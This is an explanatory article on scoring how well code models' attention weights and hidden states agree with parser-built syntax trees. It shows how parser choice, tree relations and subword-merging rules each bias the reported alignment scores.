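# Checking what code models learn against abstract syntax trees: how agreement is scored and how the scores mislead

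## Attention, hidden states and syntax trees in code models

Code models are neural networks that learn from large collections of source code and then complete, search, summarise or write programs. Most receive a program as a sequence of text fragments, without the grammar of Python or Java, so anything they learn about its nesting (that a condition belongs to a particular `if`, or that an assignment sits inside its body) comes from examples. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to find out how much of this nesting the models represent internally. They usually compare a signal from inside the model with the syntax tree that an ordinary parser builds from the same program. An "alignment score" is any number that measures how well the two agree. Interpreting the score requires knowing where the signal comes from and what kind of structure the tree is.

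### From text to hidden states

Nearly all of these models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation. Before a transformer processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into subwords, which are pieces from the model's fixed vocabulary. Most code models of the early 2020s got that vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with very small pieces and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbours into longer ones. A common word such as `if` stays whole, while a rarer name such as `exit_code` may be split into several subwords. The programming language's lexer (the first stage of a parser) divides the same text into code tokens, such as keywords, names, operators and brackets. Subword and code token boundaries often differ, so an analyst has to merge subwords into code tokens before comparing anything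 with a tree.

The snippet `if x > 0: y = x` has eight code tokens: `if`, `x`, `>`, `0`, `:`, `y`, `=` and `x`. If each token is also one subword, the model looks up a vector for each in a table, and both `x`s get the same one. Attention, which the model applies later, does not account for order by itself, so the original transformer and the BERT-style code models add a second vector that encodes position, which at this stage is the only difference between the two `x`s.

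The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position from the vectors at the positions it has access to. A position's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After a few layers, the hidden state of the last `x` may reflect that the `x` stands to the right of an equals sign, in the body of a conditional. The alignment studies try to establish whether hidden states reflect this sort of information. CodeBERT, the model they have examined most, has twelve layers, and each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers, so these eight tokens alone yield 73,728 numbers.

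### Attention weights

Attention is how information moves between positions. Each layer contains several heads, which run side by side, and each head does the same calculation with its own learned matrices. From the vector at position $i$ the head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the others, and turns the results into shares with the softmax function:

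$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is $\alpha_{ij}$, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, projects them back to the width of the hidden state and adds the result to the previous hidden state. It then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

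Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because the dot product of two long random vectors tends to be large, and large inputs push the softmax towards giving all the weight to one position. In CodeBERT, twelve heads share 768 dimensions, so $d_k$ is 64 and the divisor is 8. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022) prints the formula with the full width of the hidden state under the root, which would make the divisor nearly 28 and the weights much flatter. The error is presumably only in the printed formula, since the weights the paper analyses come from the models as they run.

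Suppose that for the token `=`, a head produces a scaled score of 2 for `y` and for the last `x`, and 0 for the other six positions, including `=` itself. The softmax denominator is then $2e^2 + 6 \approx 20.8$, so `y` and the last `x` each get a weight of about 0.36, and every other position gets about 0.05. If the head had scored all eight positions equally, each would have a weight of 0.125.

The attention weights leaving one position always sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight must go somewhere. In BERT-style models it often goes to a marker that separates stretches of input, where it has little effect, and Wan and colleagues exclude that marker from their counts for this reason. The weights are also directional. The weight from `=` to `y` can be large while the weight from `y` to `=` is close to zero, whereas a relation such as "has the same parent in the tree" is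 symmetric. CodeBERT has 144 heads, each of which produces 64 weights for the eight tokens.

### Encoders, decoders and the models under study

Every position in an encoder has access to the whole snippet, while a position in a decoder has access only to itself and earlier positions. The decoder sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Decoders need this restriction because they generate text from left to right and must not have access to the tokens they have to predict.

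Because of this restriction, the token `=` in a decoder cannot attend to the `x` that follows it, and only 36 of the 64 weights can differ from zero. With the invented scores above, the weight from `=` to `y` would rise from 0.36 to 0.55 because the last `x` no longer takes a share of the attention, even though the relation between `=` and `y` is unchanged. A difference between raw encoder weights and raw decoder weights therefore does not by itself show that the models have learned different things about syntax.

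The early studies mostly used encoders, which learn by predicting missing tokens. In BERT, the English-language model that later encoders followed, training selects 15 per cent of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask and has the model predict the originals. If the `>` in the snippet is masked, the model has to infer from the other tokens that a comparison operator is likely there. This training does not use syntax trees, so it would be interesting to find something like one inside the model.

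Wan and colleagues studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow, Sánchez Cuadrado and Sahraoui, 2022) compared those two with three other models. The literature also covers CuBERT, an early related model.

| Model | Form | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| CuBERT | encoder | 7.4 million Python files from GitHub |
| CodeBERT | encoder, 12 layers | code with natural-language descriptions |
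| GraphCodeBERT | encoder, 12 layers | the same, plus data flow between variables |
| CodeT5 | encoder and decoder, 12 layers | code with descriptions, plus C and C# code |
| CodeBERTa | encoder, 6 layers | code with descriptions |
| RoBERTa | encoder, 12 layers | natural-language text, no code corpus |

GraphCodeBERT's extra training signal is data flow, which records where a variable's value comes from, for instance that `y` gets its value from `x`. A syntax tree contains no such link, so Wan and colleagues describe this signal inaccurately as the syntax structure of code.

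All six models are small by present standards, and results about them are now of historical interest. Some of those results have not held in newer models. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado found syntax easiest to recover from the middle layers in all five of their trained models. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) instead reports a U-shaped curve in two newer models, with explicit syntax easier to recover from the early and late layers than from the middle ones.

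### Parsers and syntax trees

A parser is a program that uses the rules of a grammar to work out how the tokens in source code nest. One rule for Python might define an `if` statement as the word `if`, an expression, a colon and a block. The parser applies such rules inside one another to build a tree, with the whole program at the root and smaller constructs further down. An abstract syntax tree, or AST, is a tree of this kind that leaves out details that don't affect the program's structure, such as commas and most brackets.

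Much of the research relies on tree-sitter, a free parsing library that text editors also use. Strictly speaking its trees are not abstract. Tree-sitter's *Basic Parsing* calls them concrete syntax trees, because they contain a node for every token, punctuation included, though a user can choose to skip the nodes that stand for bare keywords and symbols. The studies of code models call them ASTs all the same. For `if x > 0: y = x` the tree looks like this:

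```
if_statement
├── if
├── comparison_operator
│   ├── x
│   ├── >
│   └── 0
├── :
└── block
    └── expression_statement
        └── assignment
            ├── y
            ├── =
            └── x
```

The `module` node at the top represents the file. The eight leaves, read from top to bottom, are the eight code tokens in their original order. Two of the `if_statement` node's four children are the tokens `if` and `:`. The other two, the comparison and the block, have children of their own. The tokens `x`, `>` and `0` share a parent and so form sibling pairs, as do `y`, `=` and the last `x`. The two `x`s name the same variable but are far apart in the tree, in different branches.

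The node `expression_statement` is easy to leave out when drawing the tree by hand because it has a single child and groups nothing that `assignment` does not already group. Tree-sitter includes it anyway. In the sample output for a small Python `if` statement in *tree-sitter 0.27.0* (Brunsfeld, 2026), the same node sits between the block and a function call. Another parser may produce a different tree for the snippet. Python's *ast* module builds a tree with `If`, `Compare` and `Assign` nodes but no leaves for `if`, `:` or `=`, so three of the eight tokens have no leaf to align with.

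Researchers score the model against the parser's tree, which they treat as ground truth. For English, people have to draw the trees, and trained annotators sometimes disagree about them. For code, a given grammar and parser assign each valid program one tree, and the parser can produce trees automatically for any number of programs. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado used 26,000 snippets in each of three languages without manual annotation. Newer tools also rely on parsers. *TokenScope* (2026) uses tree-sitter to group a model's generated tokens and its attention by syntactic unit, and *CoHalLo* (2025) compares a tree reconstructed from hidden states with the parser's tree to locate faulty lines in generated code.

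The tree describes the program correctly under one grammar, but a model that handles syntax well need not arrange its internals in the same shape. A model might track which block each token belongs to and have no counterpart to `expression_statement`. It would then score lower for missing a node that exists because a grammar's designers chose to include it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks syntactic information, and how to interpret a high score depends on what researchers want to conclude from it.

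### What a score may be taken to support

The methods came from the study of natural language. Vaswani and colleagues remarked in 2017 that many attention heads behaved in ways related to sentence structure, and by 2019 researchers were examining BERT systematically. The best-known technique from that year is John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from another model's hidden states. Theirs learns a linear transformation after which the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between them in a dependency tree, which links each word to the one it depends on. Researchers had to adjust the methods somewhat for code, because the inner nodes of an AST carry labels such as `block` that do not appear in the text.

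When a study reports that attention or hidden states "capture" syntax, it may mean that syntactic information can be read from them, that training put the information there, or that the model uses it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

An alignment score most directly measures whether syntactic information can be read from a model. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado trained a probe to rebuild whole trees from hidden states and scored the result by F1, which combines the share of predicted constructs that are correct with the share of correct constructs that the probe found. On Python code, the best layer of CodeBERT reached 0.75 out of 1, so a fairly simple procedure can recover a good part of the tree from CodeBERT's hidden states. Attention scores need more care, even as evidence that syntax can be read from the model. A head that always attends two positions ahead will connect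 `x` with `0`, and `y` with the last `x`. Both are true sibling pairs, but the head would attend two positions ahead on any text.

Showing that training put the information there requires a comparison with the same probe run on an untrained model. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado ran their probe on a copy of CodeBERT whose twelve layers had random weights and obtained 0.37, about half of CodeBERT's 0.75. (The copy kept CodeBERT's trained table of subword vectors, so it was not wholly untrained.) The large remaining gap supports the claim that training matters, but it does not show that the training has to be on code. RoBERTa, which learned from natural-language text, scored 0.68, roughly four fifths of the way from the random layers to CodeBERT. Readers who see only the 0.75 may credit all of it to what the model learned from programs, when the contribution specific to code may be rather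 small.

Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the information, which can be present in a hidden state without affecting what the model does next. To show use, an experimenter has to remove or alter the signal and check whether the model's output changes as predicted. Many studies stop before this step. For example, *CSP-Atlas* (2026) identifies neurons that respond to particular Python constructs in a small transformer, but leaves to future work the removal experiments that would confirm those neurons are "functionally active rather than epiphenomenal".

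## Turning a syntax tree into relations between tokens

An attention map for the snippet `if x > 0: y = x` is a grid with one cell for each pair of tokens. But much of the syntax tree's structure lies in inner nodes such as `block`, which don't correspond to any single token. To compare the two, researchers have to derive some property of tokens or token pairs from the tree. They usually choose labelled edges, sibling pairs, tree distance, constituents or node types, and each choice gives a different set of right answers for the same program.

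### Five relations on one snippet

A labelled edge runs from one token, the head, to another, the dependent, and carries the name of the construct that joins them. It resembles a grammatical relation in English, such as the one between a verb and its object. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, define 43 types of edge for Python. Apart from a catch-all type for any parent and child, five of these apply to the snippet:

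- from `if` to its condition
- from `if` to its body
- from the condition to the body
- from the left side of the comparison to the right (`x` to `0`)
- from the target of the assignment to its value (`y` to `x`)

Sibling pairs are simpler because the two tokens only need to share a parent, whatever it is called. In tree-sitter's tree, the comparison and the assignment supply three pairs each, and `if` and `:` form another, for a total of 7 of the 28 possible pairs. Wan and colleagues say in a footnote that they exclude pairs of tokens that are adjacent in the text, which leaves three: `if` with `:`, `x` with `0`, and `y` with the last `x`.

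Tree distance counts the edges on the path between two tokens, so each pair gets a number instead of a yes or no. Siblings are 2 edges apart. The first `x` and `y` are 6 edges apart, because the path goes up through `comparison_operator` to `if_statement` and down through `block`, `expression_statement` and `assignment`.

Some papers use "distance" for a different quantity, based on the lowest node that two neighbouring tokens have in common. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado take that node's height above the leaves, whereas *CoHalLo* takes the length of the path down to it from the root. The two measures can rank pairs differently. In the snippet, `x` and `>` meet one step above the leaves, as do `y` and `=`, so the heights are equal. But `assignment` lies three steps below `if_statement` and `comparison_operator` only one, so the path lengths differ. (Both papers first convert the tree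 so that every inner node has two children, which changes the numbers but does not remove the disagreement.)

A constituent is the stretch of tokens that one inner node covers. The distinct stretches in the snippet are the whole statement, `x > 0` and `y = x`. Counting labels as well gives five constituents, excluding the file's root node, because `block`, `expression_statement` and `assignment` all cover `y = x`. Wan and colleagues reduce each inner node to a pair of leaves, and choose one of the two at random when several leaves would qualify. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado instead score labelled constituents, and reasonably object that the random choice makes the score partly random.

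Node types can serve as labels for single tokens or pairs of tokens. The parent of the first `x` is a `comparison_operator` and the parent of the last `x` is an `assignment`, so labelling each token with its parent's type distinguishes two tokens with identical text. For a pair of neighbouring tokens, the label can be the type of their lowest common ancestor, which is `if_statement` for `0` and `:`.

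### What the relations miss

None of the five relations records that the two `x`s are the same variable. They are not siblings, no named edge joins them, and their tree distance of 6 is the largest in the snippet. The only constituent that contains both is the whole statement. An attention head that linked each variable to its previous mention would be useful for predicting code, but it would score badly against sibling pairs or tree distance. The relations capture data flow from `x` to `y` better, but only because the assignment happens to put both names under one parent. If the value of `y` came from an assignment three lines earlier, the syntax tree would contain no direct link to it.

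These relations also leave out scope. Tree-sitter's grammars for Java and Python both have a node called `block`. In Java, a variable declared inside a block is unavailable after the block ends. In Python, the body of an `if` opens no new scope, so later code can still use a variable assigned there. A model that tracked which names are available at each point would need to treat the two kinds of block differently, but no score based on these relations would reward it for doing so.

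Each relation also loses some information. Sibling pairs leave out the link between a condition and the body it controls, since `x > 0` and `y = x` have different parents. Labelled edges include that link, but Shen and colleagues' five named edges cover `>`, `:` and `=` only as parts of longer stretches of code. Unlabelled constituents don't distinguish a comparison from an assignment, and neither does tree distance, which also has no labels. Node types can distinguish the two, but they don't show which tokens belong to which of several assignments.

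### How far nearness in the text gets

Tokens that are close in the tree tend to be close in the text, so a signal that tracks only word order can agree with the tree to some degree. In the eight-token example, four of the seven pairs of neighbouring tokens are siblings, compared with three of the other 21 pairs. Tree distance is also related to position. Over all 28 pairs, the rank correlation between tree distance and the number of positions separating the two tokens is 0.61, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the pairs in the same order.

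Constituents are unbroken stretches of text, so any procedure that groups neighbouring tokens will find some of them. Node types depend more on the token itself than on nearness. A `>` in Python is almost always part of a comparison, so a model could predict its label from the symbol alone.

Labelled edges are harder to characterise because the types differ so much. Shen and colleagues count 22 types whose heads and dependents are on average fewer than ten tokens apart and 12 with a larger average, which exceeds 100 tokens for some. A positional rule can still predict a relation across a long gap if the gap is always the same length, and short gaps may be very regular. For example, when a single name is the target of an assignment, the value begins exactly two tokens later.

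### The same code under different parsers

All the figures above, except the labelled edges, are for tree-sitter's concrete tree with every node kept. Tree-sitter's documentation calls the nodes for bare keywords and symbols anonymous and the others named. Skipping the anonymous nodes gives something close to an abstract tree. Python's *ast* module builds an abstract tree directly. The table shows the snippet under these options and under a common simplification that merges each single-child node into its child.

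| Tree for `if x > 0: y = x` | Tokens with a leaf | Sibling pairs | Edges from first `x` to `y` | Inner nodes below the file's root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-sitter, all nodes | 8 | 7 of 28 | 6 | 5 |
| Tree-sitter, named nodes only | 4 | 2 of 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Tree-sitter, one-child nodes merged | 8 | 7 of 28 | 4 | 3 |
| Python *ast* | 5 | 4 of 10 | 4 | 3 |

In *ast*, the body of an `if` is a list attached to the `If` node, and the assignment is directly in that list. The path from `x` to `y` therefore passes only through `Compare`, `If` and `Assign`. The row counts `Gt`, the node for "greater than", as the leaf for `>`, and ignores the markers that record whether code reads or writes a name. Python's documentation lists source positions only for statements and expressions, and `Gt` is neither, so an analyst has to infer which character in the text it corresponds to.

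Attribute names are a larger gap. In `snake.colour`, *ast* stores `colour` as a bare string inside the `Attribute` node, with no node of its own. Attribute access is the most frequent named relation in CodeSyntax, Shen and colleagues' dataset, with 158,797 cases in Python. They still build their edges from *ast*, but they first split the code into tokens with Python's separate *tokenize* module and then attach the relations to those tokens. This also lets an edge start at `if`, which has no leaf in *ast*.

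For Java, Shen and colleagues use the parser from Eclipse JDT, the Java tools of the Eclipse code editor. Its tree for `if (x > 0) y = x;` has an `ExpressionStatement` node around the assignment but no `Block`, so the distance from the `x` in the condition to `y` is 5. Putting braces around the assignment adds a `Block` node and raises the distance to 6 without changing what the program does.

*Evaluating the Impact of Source Code Parsers on ML4SE Models* (Utkin, Spirin and colleagues, 2022) measured such differences by running eight Java parsers over the same methods, keeping only methods that all eight could parse. The median tree had 28 nodes with JavaParser, 31 with JDT, 60 with tree-sitter and 109 with Spoon, so the largest median was nearly four times the smallest. Every pair of parsers differed significantly on at least three of five measures of size, shape and vocabulary. However,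 with some 300,000 trees, a significance test will detect even trivial differences, so the medians are better evidence that the parsers differ substantially.

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation*, compared four of the parsers and also found JDT's trees the smallest and most abstract. ANTLR's trees were the largest in their comparison, whereas Utkin and colleagues' median for ANTLR, 56 nodes, is slightly below tree-sitter's. The two results need not conflict, because ANTLR and tree-sitter both generate parsers from a grammar that someone else may have written, and the same tool can produce different trees with different grammars.

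Both groups also tested whether the choice of parser affects models that receive the tree as input. In Utkin and colleagues' experiments on predicting method names, one model's F1 score was 27 per cent higher with the best parser than with the worst, and another's was 5.5 per cent higher. The best parser differed between the two models. These experiments do not measure alignment, since CodeBERT and similar models never receive the tree, but they suggest that the choice of parser is more than an implementation detail.

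### Punctuation, comments, wrappers and blocks

Punctuation can dominate a count of sibling pairs. In tree-sitter's tree for the call `f(a, b, c)`, the argument list has seven children: three names, two commas and two brackets. Only three of their 21 sibling pairs join two arguments. An attention head that attends from each argument to a nearby comma would score well on the full tree but zero on the named nodes alone. Both counts are valid, but a reader who takes "siblings" to mean related parts of a program probably has the three argument pairs in mind.

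Comments raise a similar problem because *ast* discards them, while tree-sitter keeps them as nodes. If the model's input includes comments but the ground truth doesn't, attention to a comment can never count as correct, however informative the comment is. If the tree includes them, they can change relations between other tokens. For example, when the parser places a comment inside a block that had one child, the block gains a second, so a rule that merges one-child nodes no longer applies to it.

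A second statement in the body has the same effect. With one-child nodes merged, the first `x` and `y` in the snippet are 4 edges apart. Adding another assignment after `y = x` gives `block` two children, so it is no longer merged. The distance becomes 5, even though the relation between `x` and `y` is unchanged.

Leaving the wrappers in place can also inflate the score, as an example from Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado shows. The correct tree contains four constituents: a `block`, an `expression_statement`, an `assignment` and a `break_statement`. The predicted tree contains the first two but labels the assignment as `augmented_assignment` (the type for `+=`) and omits the `break_statement`. Two of the three predicted constituents are right, and the correct tree has four, so the F1 is 0.57. But the `expression_statement` covers exactly the same tokens as the assignment. If this wrapper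 were removed from both trees, one of the two predicted constituents would be right, the correct tree would have three, and the F1 would fall to 0.40 for the same mistakes.

The dependent of a labelled edge can be a whole block, but an attention weight goes to one token, so scoring needs a rule for which tokens count as a hit. For example, the edge from `if` to its body has the dependent `y = x`, which is three tokens long. A random choice among the seven tokens other than `if` succeeds one time in seven if only `y` counts, and three times in seven if any token of the body counts. Shen and colleagues report results for the first token, the last token and any token. For Java, they also test how much the semicolons that end statements affect the last-token and any-token results.

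### Grammar design as ground truth

People design grammars for purposes such as compiling code or colouring it in an editor, so some of their decisions are close to arbitrary for a model. Python's documentation explains that *ast* collapses `a or b or c` into one node with three values. The chain `a + b + c` instead becomes one addition nested inside another. The names `a` and `c` are therefore 2 edges apart in the first expression and 3 in the second. A model that represented both chains the same way would disagree with the tree on at least one of them.

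The ground truth can also change while the model stays the same. Python's documentation warns that the abstract syntax may change with each release. Version 3.9, for example, removed the `Index` node that had wrapped simple indices, which shortened the distance between `l` and `1` in `l[1]` from 3 to 2.

If researchers score every model against the same trees, arbitrary choices in building those trees affect all the models, so the scores can reasonably be used to rank two models or two layers within one study. The ranking may still favour a model that happens to group code as the chosen grammar does. Sharing trees within a study also doesn't help readers interpret the absolute size of a score or compare scores between papers. For example, if a paper reports that 60 per cent of a head's strong attention falls on sibling pairs, readers need to know which tree supplied the pairs to interpret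 that figure.

### What a paper needs to report

Utkin and colleagues complain that machine-learning papers often omit the details of parsing or name a tool without explaining the choice. Among alignment papers, Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado name tree-sitter, set out their conversion rules and publish their code and data. Wan and colleagues name no parser, though node names such as `if_statement` and `block` suggest tree-sitter. They also describe `if`, `exit_code`, `not` and `None` as belonging to one "motif structure", their term for a node and its children. In tree-sitter's tree, `if` is a child of `if_statement` and the others are inside the comparison, so their formal rule, which requires a common parent, would not pair `if` with any of them. The paper does not make clear whether they used a different tree or described the example loosely.

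To make the ground truth reproducible, a paper has to state the parser and its version, and for tree-sitter or ANTLR the grammar version too. For *ast*, the Python release is enough. The paper should also describe any software used between the parser and the analysis. Utkin and colleagues, for instance, obtained JDT's trees through another tool, GumTree. They describe JDT as keeping all information about the source, including formatting, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 31 nodes unless an intermediate step removed some of that information.

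The paper also has to report whether anonymous nodes and comments stayed in the tree after parsing, whether one-child nodes were merged, and how nodes with many children became binary ones. It has to define the relation between tokens, including whether neighbouring tokens count and which token represents a block, and give a rule for code that fails to parse. *ast* rejects a file with a syntax error, while tree-sitter returns a tree even for unfinished code, so the two can produce different test sets from the same programs.

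Much of this would be easy to check if papers printed the derived relation for one short snippet. If a paper lists seven sibling pairs for `if x > 0: y = x`, a reader can infer that it kept punctuation and counted pairs of adjacent tokens. If it lists three, it probably excluded adjacent pairs, as Wan and colleagues do, and if it lists two, it probably used a tree with only named nodes.

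## Matching the model's subwords to code tokens

A syntax tree relates code tokens, but a model's attention weights are between subwords. In `if x > 0: y = x`, CodeBERT's tokeniser produces exactly one subword for each code token. Most real code has longer names and denser punctuation, so subwords and code tokens often don't match one to one. The rule an analyst uses to merge subwords into code tokens can then raise or lower an alignment score by itself.

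### How byte-pair encoding cuts up code

Byte-pair encoding learns its merges before the model is trained, and the tokeniser applies them to each new program in the order it learned them. The merges depend on frequency, not grammar, so a name can split in odd places. In *TokDrift*, a study of how tokenisation affects code models, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) report that Llama 3's tokeniser splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`. The same name written as `sorted_lst` becomes `sorted` and `_lst`.

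Before any merging, fixed pre-tokenisation rules divide the text into chunks, and no subword can cross a chunk boundary. These rules largely determine how the tokeniser handles spaces and punctuation. They usually attach a space to the word after it, so the second subword of the snippet is ` x`, including the space. Newlines and indentation sometimes become separate subwords and sometimes merge with the punctuation before them. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, `():` and the newline after it form a single subword.

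Indirect evidence suggests that tokenisers already handle keywords well. *LangMAP* (2026) adapts tokenisers to particular languages and compares the results with the originals for eight tokenisers and nine programming languages. The share of names whose boundaries agree with the syntax tree rose by 2.8 percentage points, and the share of delimiters by 3.0. The share for keywords rose by only 0.3 points, probably because most already had the right boundaries.

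### Mapping by character offsets

The lexer and the tokeniser can both output the start and end position of each piece of text, so analysts usually match subwords to code tokens by character position. Counting from 0, the first `x` in the snippet is character 3, and the subword ` x` covers characters 2 and 3, so the two overlap and the subword is matched to `x`. When the tokeniser splits a name into several subwords, each one is matched to that name because it overlaps no other code token.

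Some subwords don't overlap any code token that has visible text. For instance, Llama 3's tokeniser doesn't attach spaces to digits, so the space before `0` becomes a separate subword. The analyst can discard such subwords or keep them as extra candidates, and this decision can greatly affect the score. Shen and colleagues examined 50 cases in which CuBERT's best head failed to link a Python `for` to the body of its loop. In 46 of them, the head's strongest attention went to a space or tab. If whitespace had been excluded, the candidate with the next-strongest attention would have counted instead, and it might have been correct in some cases.

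The list of code tokens can also need correcting. For *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) used the token lists from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions. Those lists split `**kwargs` into `*`, `*` and `kwargs`, although `**` is a single operator in Python, so they rejoined the asterisks before mapping subwords to tokens.

### Subwords that straddle two code tokens

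The snippet becomes `if x>0:y=x` without its optional spaces. Many newer tokenisers can merge a punctuation mark with the letters after it, so `:y` and `=x` can each be one subword, leaving six subwords for eight code tokens. Li and colleagues' examples include `:i`, `+len` and `.factor`, which is the start of `.factorial`.

In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the right edge of a punctuation character falls inside a subword, using 200 snippets in each of six programming languages. For Python, the rate was 68 per cent with the tokenisers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3, and 25 per cent with Gemma's. These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty for alignment studies, because the boundary inside `==` counts as a mismatch even though `==` is a single code token.

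*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing subword boundaries with the leaves of tree-sitter's trees. Across 15 languages, Llama 3's tokeniser placed boundaries at both ends of only 51 per cent of leaves. When Meister trained tokenisers on identical data with different pre-tokenisation rules, GPT-2's rules gave 75 per cent, GPT-4o's gave 55 per cent, and a tokeniser that isolated every punctuation mark reached 100 per cent. The measure evidently ignores leading spaces, because that last tokeniser also attaches them to words. CodeBERT's tokeniser follows the GPT-2 rules, so the early studies had fewer subwords that crossed leaf boundaries than a study of a current model would.

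With GPT-4o's rules, agreement fell as the tokeniser was trained on more code, from 68 per cent with English alone to 55 per cent when code made up 15 per cent of the text and 52 per cent when it made up half. This is probably because combinations such as `():` are so frequent in code that they become single entries in the vocabulary.

A subword that straddles two code tokens can hide agreement with the tree. The two code tokens in `:y` are 5 edges apart but share one hidden state, so a probe that estimates tree distance from hidden states will put them at distance 0 whatever the model has learned. Straddling can also create agreement when an analyst assigns `=x` to both of its code tokens, because one strong attention weight from `y` then counts as two correct sibling pairs.

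*TokenScope* resolves such cases by assigning each subword to the highest-priority syntactic unit it overlaps. Names rank above delimiters, so all of `.factor` goes to `factorial` and none to the dot. Every subword then belongs to one unit, but statistics about delimiters come only from those that have a subword of their own. An analyst could instead divide the subword's attention weight in proportion to the characters each code token contributes, which preserves the total but assumes that attention spreads evenly over characters. For an alignment score, it seems safer to leave out pairs that involve a shared subword and report how many there were.

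Tokenising every code token separately would also remove the overlaps. But it would split some text that the model normally receives as one subword, producing sequences that were rare or absent in its training data. Xu and colleagues studied prompts that end at such a boundary. In a task that only required copying a given text, the models' accuracy fell by 60 to 95 per cent. A forced boundary in the middle of a program may do less damage, but the analyst would still be measuring the model under unusual conditions.

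### Rules for merging

After the mapping, each code token $A$ has a set of $|A|$ subwords. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the attention weight from subword $i$ to subword $j$. Three rules turn these into a single weight from code token $A$ to code token $B$:

$$w^{\text{sum}}_{AB} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B}\alpha_{ij}$$

$$w^{\text{mean}}_{AB} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B}\alpha_{ij}$$

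$$w^{\text{first}}_{AB} = \alpha_{a_1 b_1}$$

In the last formula, $a_1$ and $b_1$ are the first subwords of the two code tokens. The sum rule adds the weights over the subwords of $B$ and averages them over the subwords of $A$, so the weights leaving a code token still sum to 1 if no subword is left out. The mean rule also divides by the number of subwords in $B$, so the total falls below 1 whenever some code token has several subwords.

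Shen and colleagues sum the weights, following the method Kevin Clark and colleagues used for BERT in 2019. Anand and colleagues take the mean, which they describe as standard practice, and report that Wan and colleagues did the same. The first-piece rule is simple, but it discards most of the attention a long name receives.

For hidden states the usual rule is the mean:

$$h_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i$$

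Anand and colleagues use it, while Li and colleagues take the state of the last subword. Taking the last subword suits decoders, in which only that subword's state can include information from the whole name. The state at `sorted` in `sortedLst` is computed without `L` or `st`, so a first-subword rule would leave out part of the name.

Averaging also tends to shorten vectors. Suppose the four pieces of a name have hidden states of length 1 at right angles to one another. Their mean has length 0.5, and its squared distance from a one-piece token, also of length 1 and at right angles to all four, is 1.25. The squared distance between two such one-piece tokens would be 2. Real hidden states are not so neatly arranged, and a trained probe can correct for some of the effect, but averaging could still make split names appear closer to other tokens for reasons unrelated to the tree.

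### What merging does to long names

Suppose a token gives a total attention of 0.16 to a name split into four subwords and 0.06 to a keyword that is a single subword. Under the mean rule, the name scores 0.04 and the keyword 0.06. Anand and colleagues count a weight above 0.05 as a link, so only the keyword would qualify, even though the name received well over twice as much attention. Under the sum rule, both would qualify.

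The sum rule has the opposite bias. In `if x > 0: _exit_code = x`, GPT-2's rules split `_exit_code` into four subwords (`_`, `exit`, `_` and `code`), so the eight code tokens become 11 subwords. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each subword 0.09. Summing gives `_exit_code` 0.36, four times as much as any other code token, so a test that picks the most attended token would always choose it.

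A head that always attends to the next subword shows the effect at both ends of a pair. From `:`, it puts all its attention on the first of the four pieces of `_exit_code`, and only the last of those pieces attends to `=`. The table compares these cases.

| Attention before merging | Sum | Mean | First piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to each of a name's four pieces | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 to a one-piece keyword | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
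| Even attention, to `_exit_code` | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Even attention, to any one-piece token | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Next-subword head, `:` to `_exit_code` | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Next-subword head, `_exit_code` to `=` | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With averaging and a cut-off of 0.3, which Wan and colleagues used, the next-subword head would appear to link one-piece tokens to their neighbours but leave out `_exit_code`. An analyst might conclude that the head relates keywords and operators but not names, although its attention depends only on position. A cut-off of 0.05 removes this false contrast for this head, but it can return for heads with weaker attention.

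Neither the mean nor the sum is neutral for every head. The fair rule depends on how a head distributes weight across a name's subwords, which nobody knows in advance. The mean is fair if the head weighs each subword independently, and the sum is fair if the head gives a fixed amount to the name as a unit. If the head puts all the weight on one subword, such as the last, taking the largest weight would be fairer than averaging.

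Knowing the direction of the bias still helps when weighing a result. Shen and colleagues found that CuBERT often attended to brackets when it should have attended to a function's argument. Brackets accounted for 45 of the 50 errors they inspected for Python calls. Their sum rule favours names split into several pieces, so splitting is unlikely to explain these errors. A finding that names receive little attention is less reliable if the weights were averaged.

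### The gap between keywords and names

Anand and colleagues report that attention links keywords and punctuation to one another, and names to other names, but mostly fails to link keywords to names. Names break into pieces more often than keywords do, so averaging pushes more of their weights below the 0.05 cut-off. Part of the reported gap could therefore come from the tokeniser and the merging rule. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can introduce "minor discrepancies", but it reduces the weights for a name in four pieces fourfold.

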